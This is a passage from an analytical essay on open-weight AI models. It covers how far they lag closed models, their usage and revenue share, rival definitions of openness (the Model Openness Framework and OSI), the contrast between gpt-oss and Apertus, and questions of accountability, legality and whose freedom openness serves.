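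Other estimates of the lag range from about three to seven months. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

Relative performance varies widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, led a ranking for building websites but was 92 rating points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. With a lead of that size, Fable 5 would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. Developers ran most of the tests in this comparison themselves, which is a reason for some caution about the exact gaps.

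### Who uses them and who gets paid

Krikorian writes that open models do "about a third of the world's AI work" but collect about 4 percent of the money. These figures shouldn't be paired, because the revenue figure covers OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when open models had about a fifth of use, according to Business Standard's (2026) account of Mozilla's findings. "The world's" is also too broad for data from a single service.

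Open models' small share of revenue mostly reflects their low prices. Eastwood puts the average price in that period at 23 cents per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. At those prices, open models would bring in only about 3 percent of revenue with a fifth of use, and about 6 percent with a third. Low prices benefit customers but give developers less reason to pay for the next open model.

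OpenRouter is an imperfect guide to the wider market. Its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are probably more open to alternatives than most. It misses chatbot subscriptions and direct sales by closed developers, but also open models that people run on their own machines. Mozilla's other main source, a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers by the research firm SlashData, avoids some of these problems (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). It found that 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. But only 51 percent had put an open model into a working product, against 63 percent for closed models, and larger companies did little better with open models than small companies did. Mozilla blames a lack of mature tools and support.

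Use of open models has grown since the 2025 revenue figures. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and DeepSeek passed Google in weekly requests. Use has also grown outside OpenRouter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March.

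Chinese companies supply most of the leading open models. They built seven of those eight models on OpenRouter, and Hugging Face reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the previous year. Besides Moonshot and DeepSeek, the main Chinese developers include Alibaba and Z.ai. Alternatives include Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States. Open weights have therefore reduced the power of a few American companies partly by making users depend on a few Chinese ones. Users would depend even more on a hosted service, because neither the Chinese developers nor their government can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. But either could still hold back the next one.

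### Power over access and power to do harm

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path" because developers can't monitor abuse or cut off access once the weights are public. Krikorian replies that cutting off access affects only a company's own customers, and that many capable open models come from developers outside Washington's reach. This is a good reason not to expect much from American restrictions alone, but it doesn't show that releasing a still more capable model would be harmless.

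Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says open weights could be the difference between being "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs", because people can own an open model outright, but it also expects criminals to use such models for hacking. The essay opposes spending political effort on an immediate ban. It predicts that governments would act after a first, limited disaster, but concedes that AI could advance too fast for a limited bioterrorist attack to come first as a warning.

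For Krikorian, concentrated power means that a few companies control the systems everyone else depends on and can make it expensive to leave. Amodei's concern leads to a different measure, which is how much damage one person can do with a model that nobody can take away. A shorter gap between open and closed models eases the problem Krikorian describes because customers have a better alternative. But it worsens the one that concerns Amodei, because defenders have less time to prepare before anyone can download the same capability.

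## What open access does for innovation, reproducibility and accountability

The Mozilla statement that Behlendorf signed also promises faster research, easier entry for newcomers and more public accountability. In software, publishing the source code went a long way towards all of these. With AI models they require different things:

- Adapting a model takes its weights and a licence that permits changes.
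- Reproducing it takes the training data, the code and the computing power to run the training again.
- Holding its developer to account takes documentation of what the developer did, and somebody with the power to act on it.

Most open-weight releases supply what people need for adaptation and little of the rest.

### Innovation from weights alone

Developers can innovate a great deal with only a model's weights. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for people who manage open source inside organisations, record a common objection to stricter definitions of openness, which is that developers have made thousands of versions of Meta's Llama, some with new capabilities, without its training code or data-processing code.

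Licensing is often a weak point of open models. Toscano studied about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, and according to OSI's summary of his talk, nearly 60 percent of those labelled "open" had no licence at all, so users can't easily tell what they may do with them. Other developers write their own terms. Alibaba's Qwen licence, for example, limits use in products with more than 100 million active users.

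Weights alone are also enough for much research. When researchers test a method on an open-weight model, outsiders can repeat the work on the same model. They may not be able to do that with a hosted model, because its developer can change or withdraw it. But where a small model is enough for the experiment, the need for reproducibility does not justify releasing the most capable models.

The economic evidence is less direct. The $9 trillion figure that Zemlin cited in Amsterdam is an estimate of what companies would spend if each had to write its own version of the open-source software it uses. The same researchers estimate that writing all of it once would cost only about $4 billion, so nearly all the value comes from reuse. Open weights can be reused in the same way, because one developer pays for the training and everyone else can use the result. But many companies would have bought a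 commercial product instead of writing their own, so the $9 trillion figure overstates what they gain from openness. Nagle and Yue's estimate of $24.8 billion in possible savings on AI is far smaller, partly because they compared open models with the closed ones that customers bought.

Meta commissioned the Linux Foundation's study of Canada, *The Value of Open Source AI for the Canadian Economy* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026), which reviewed existing literature and collected no new data on the economy. It reports that AI could add up to 9 percent to Canada's GDP by 2035 and $180 billion a year by 2030, and that generative AI could raise productivity by 8 percent and create over 35,000 jobs. These forecasts are for AI in general, and none of them estimates how much Canada would lose if it used only closed models.

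Carter and Hermansen cite some evidence about openness itself, from an earlier Linux Foundation report in which organisations that adopted open models saved more money and got products to market faster than those that relied solely on proprietary ones. The comparison is useful, but companies with strong engineering teams are probably more likely to choose open models and to do well with them.

### What a complete release contains

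White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, set out the Linux Foundation's scheme for grading releases. Behlendorf is not among the authors. They distinguish completeness, meaning how many parts of a model its developer releases, from openness, meaning whether each part has a licence that lets people freely use, study, change and share it. They list 17 components and sort them into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below:

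- Class III, Open Model, is the lowest. It requires the model's architecture, its final weights, a technical report, test results, and short descriptions of the model and its data, known as a model card and a data card.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the data used in the tests.
- Class I, Open Science, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a detailed research paper and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

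In *MOT*, a 2026 presentation on a tool for applying the framework, Le Hors explains what each class lets users do. With Class III, they can fine-tune a model and build a product on it. Class II also lets them understand the training process and check the developer's test scores. Only Class I lets them audit the whole process or reproduce a similar model.

The Open Source Initiative bases its definition of open-source AI on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release every dataset, but they must describe all the training data, including any they cannot share, and say where others can get the data that is public or for sale.

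| Component | Lowest framework class that requires it | OSI definition |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and final weights | III | Required |
| Model card and test results | III | Optional |
| Training code and code to run the model | II | Required |
| Code and data for tests | II | Optional |
| Code that prepared the training data | I | Required |
| Training datasets | I | Detailed description and sources |
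| Intermediate checkpoints | I | Optional |

The Open Source Initiative's requirements don't line up neatly with the framework's classes, though its checklist compares them to a bar laid across those classes. A developer could meet OSI's requirements without publishing a model card or test results, which even Class III requires. A developer who reached Class II could still fall short of OSI's requirements by withholding the code that prepared the data. OSI focuses mainly on what people need to change a system. The framework also covers some of what they need to judge it, so it is more useful for accountability.

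OSI's compromise on data has critics on both sides. *Charting Strategic Directions for Global Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Osborne, 2025) reports that some people reject any training data that the developer can't pass on, while others think that publishing even the code and data OSI asks for is too burdensome. Medical records illustrate the difficulty, since a hospital may have good reasons to train a model on records it could never publish. According to the OSPO Alliance slides, the Free Software Foundation would call an application built on such a model nonfree, but says that using it could be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy expected a reasonable answer on training data to take at least a decade.

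Both schemes rule out licences that restrict what people may use a model for, so White and colleagues don't count Llama 2's licence as open source. Carter and Hermansen take their definition of an open model from the same framework, so Llama 2 would not qualify as open in their study, which Meta paid for.

### gpt-oss and Apertus

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a typical open-weight release from a large company. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) announced the two models under a separate usage policy and the Apache 2.0 licence, which comes from the foundation Behlendorf once led. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, found "minimal disclosure otherwise". Without the training data and code, gpt-oss can't rank above Class III. It may not even qualify for Class III, since the framework requires a data card and the usage policy could count as a restriction.

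Apertus, the Swiss public model, is near the other end of the scale. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe two versions trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, the larger with 70 billion weights. They released the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code, tests and scripts for reassembling the training data from openly available sources. That appears to satisfy OSI's definition. It also satisfies Class I if the scripts count as supplying the datasets, which is a reasonable reading but not the only one.

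Developers can publish a full recipe, but few do, and those who make the best-known models generally don't. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that OSI's definition requires. Apertus presumably wasn't among them, because Mozilla praises the Swiss consortium behind it for a complete release in the same report. OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also comes with its training data and code, and it scored highest when Artificial Analysis ranked models by openness.

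### Why this weakens the comparison with Apache

Anyone could edit Apache's source code and rebuild the whole program on an ordinary computer, but people who download an open-weight model have no equivalent of that source code. Michael Yuan, who founded the open-source group GOSIM, compares weights to "compiled binaries", the machine-readable programs that companies ship when they keep the source code private. Osborne includes the comparison in a Linux Foundation report, although the foundation's own 2026 case for open weights relies heavily on the precedent of open-source software.

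Yuan's comparison is a little harsh, because developers can change a model's behaviour considerably by fine-tuning its weights, and a compiled program is much harder to change in a similar way. But without the original training data, they cannot measure how removing a group of documents would affect the model, or check whether the data included questions from a test. They have to rely on what the model's creator tells them.

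The Open Source Initiative argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that when developers withhold data and code, their decisions become defaults that everyone who builds on the model inherits but can't see. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so these defaults affect many people.

Complete documentation solves only part of the problem. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used up to 4,096 processors to train Apertus, so very few readers could follow their recipe. Even a group that could afford to would probably end up with slightly different weights, and the difference wouldn't show that anybody had lied. The checkpoints and data scripts are more useful to most researchers, who can study how the model changed during training without paying to repeat it. The software precedent therefore supports Apertus and OLMo much better than it supports gpt-oss,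 though none of them can be rebuilt as cheaply and routinely as Apache could.

### Documentation and the power to act on it

Publishing more about a model doesn't by itself make anyone accountable for it. The Mozilla Foundation, which organised the statement Behlendorf signed, has warned that "openness" can become a facade that shields organisations from scrutiny. *Open Source and the Future of AI* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026), a Linux Foundation account of a forum for AI executives, reports that participants valued open models because auditors can inspect the reasoning that led to a decision, but complained that the law lacks clear rules on who is accountable when an AI agent misbehaves. Without such rules, an auditor could show what went wrong and nobody would have to fix it or pay for the damage.

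A regulator with strong legal powers can demand documents from a closed developer, so it doesn't need public weights. Public documentation matters more where regulators are weak or slow, since journalists, academics and people with a grievance can use it too.

Open access also makes breaches of the law easier to find, and David Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at Ai2, thinks there are many. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), he accepts that open models help researchers run stable experiments, reproduce results and study a model's internal workings. But he objects that developers use these benefits to excuse copyright infringement, breach of contract and privacy violations. He argues that they build these problems into a model and then give it to everybody, and he sees no reason why they should get exemptions that closed developers don't.

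He would make an exception for genuine research, under four conditions. The institution must be a nonprofit, and the main purpose of the activity must be scientific research, not product development. Everything it releases must carry a licence that forbids commercial use and requires others to share their versions on the same terms. Only verified researchers at nonprofit institutions may have access. A model released on these terms would not meet OSI's definition or the framework, which both require that use be allowed for any purpose. Apache would not have met the four conditions, since anyone could download it and IBM built a business around it.

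The best reply to Atkinson is to build an open model that needs no exemption. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tried to do this with Apertus. They excluded websites whose owners had disallowed AI crawlers, and applied those refusals retroactively to text others had already collected. They filtered out personal information and material with restrictive licences, and changed the training method so that the model would rarely repeat its sources word for word. In their tests, this worked even for passages repeated 128 times during training.

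This seriously tries to answer the objection, but it doesn't settle the legal question. A website owner who never blocked crawlers has not necessarily agreed to anything, and Atkinson calls the appeal to "publicly available" material a fallacy. Still, his own examples show why documentation is useful. He cites a Stanford investigation which found that developers had trained image models on child abuse material. Outsiders can establish such findings much more reliably when they can search the training data. Developers who publish their data also make themselves easier to sue, which gives less careful developers a reason to release only the weights.

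### Whose freedom

Even a lawful and fully documented model may do little for people who can't program. In an October 2026 essay for his newsletter *Technology and Society*, Shreeharsh Kelkar argues that the free software movement set out to free computer users, but that open source ended up freeing developers instead. The two groups overlapped early on, when research labs wrote much of their own software and universities could modify the Unix they licensed from Bell Labs for as little as $150. Kelkar doesn't see the later change as a betrayal. He thinks people who want open AI also have different aims, which they will have to reconcile even if they currently agree on open weights as the means.

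Apache fits Behlendorf's account. Despite its founders' ideals, only the people who ran websites gained control. Visitors benefited from a web that no single company owned, but they gained no say over the servers they visited.

Kelkar's critics can reply that institutions often use this freedom on other people's behalf. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with Apertus and so avoids sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs the model on its own machines and has built a tool to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. Its readers benefit without handling the weights themselves, though they depend on Bajour to use the tool well, as they would if it ran on a closed model.

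Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models under a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. Those communities gain power over the technology partly by limiting what outsiders can do with their data, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of openness that requires permission to use the data for any purpose.
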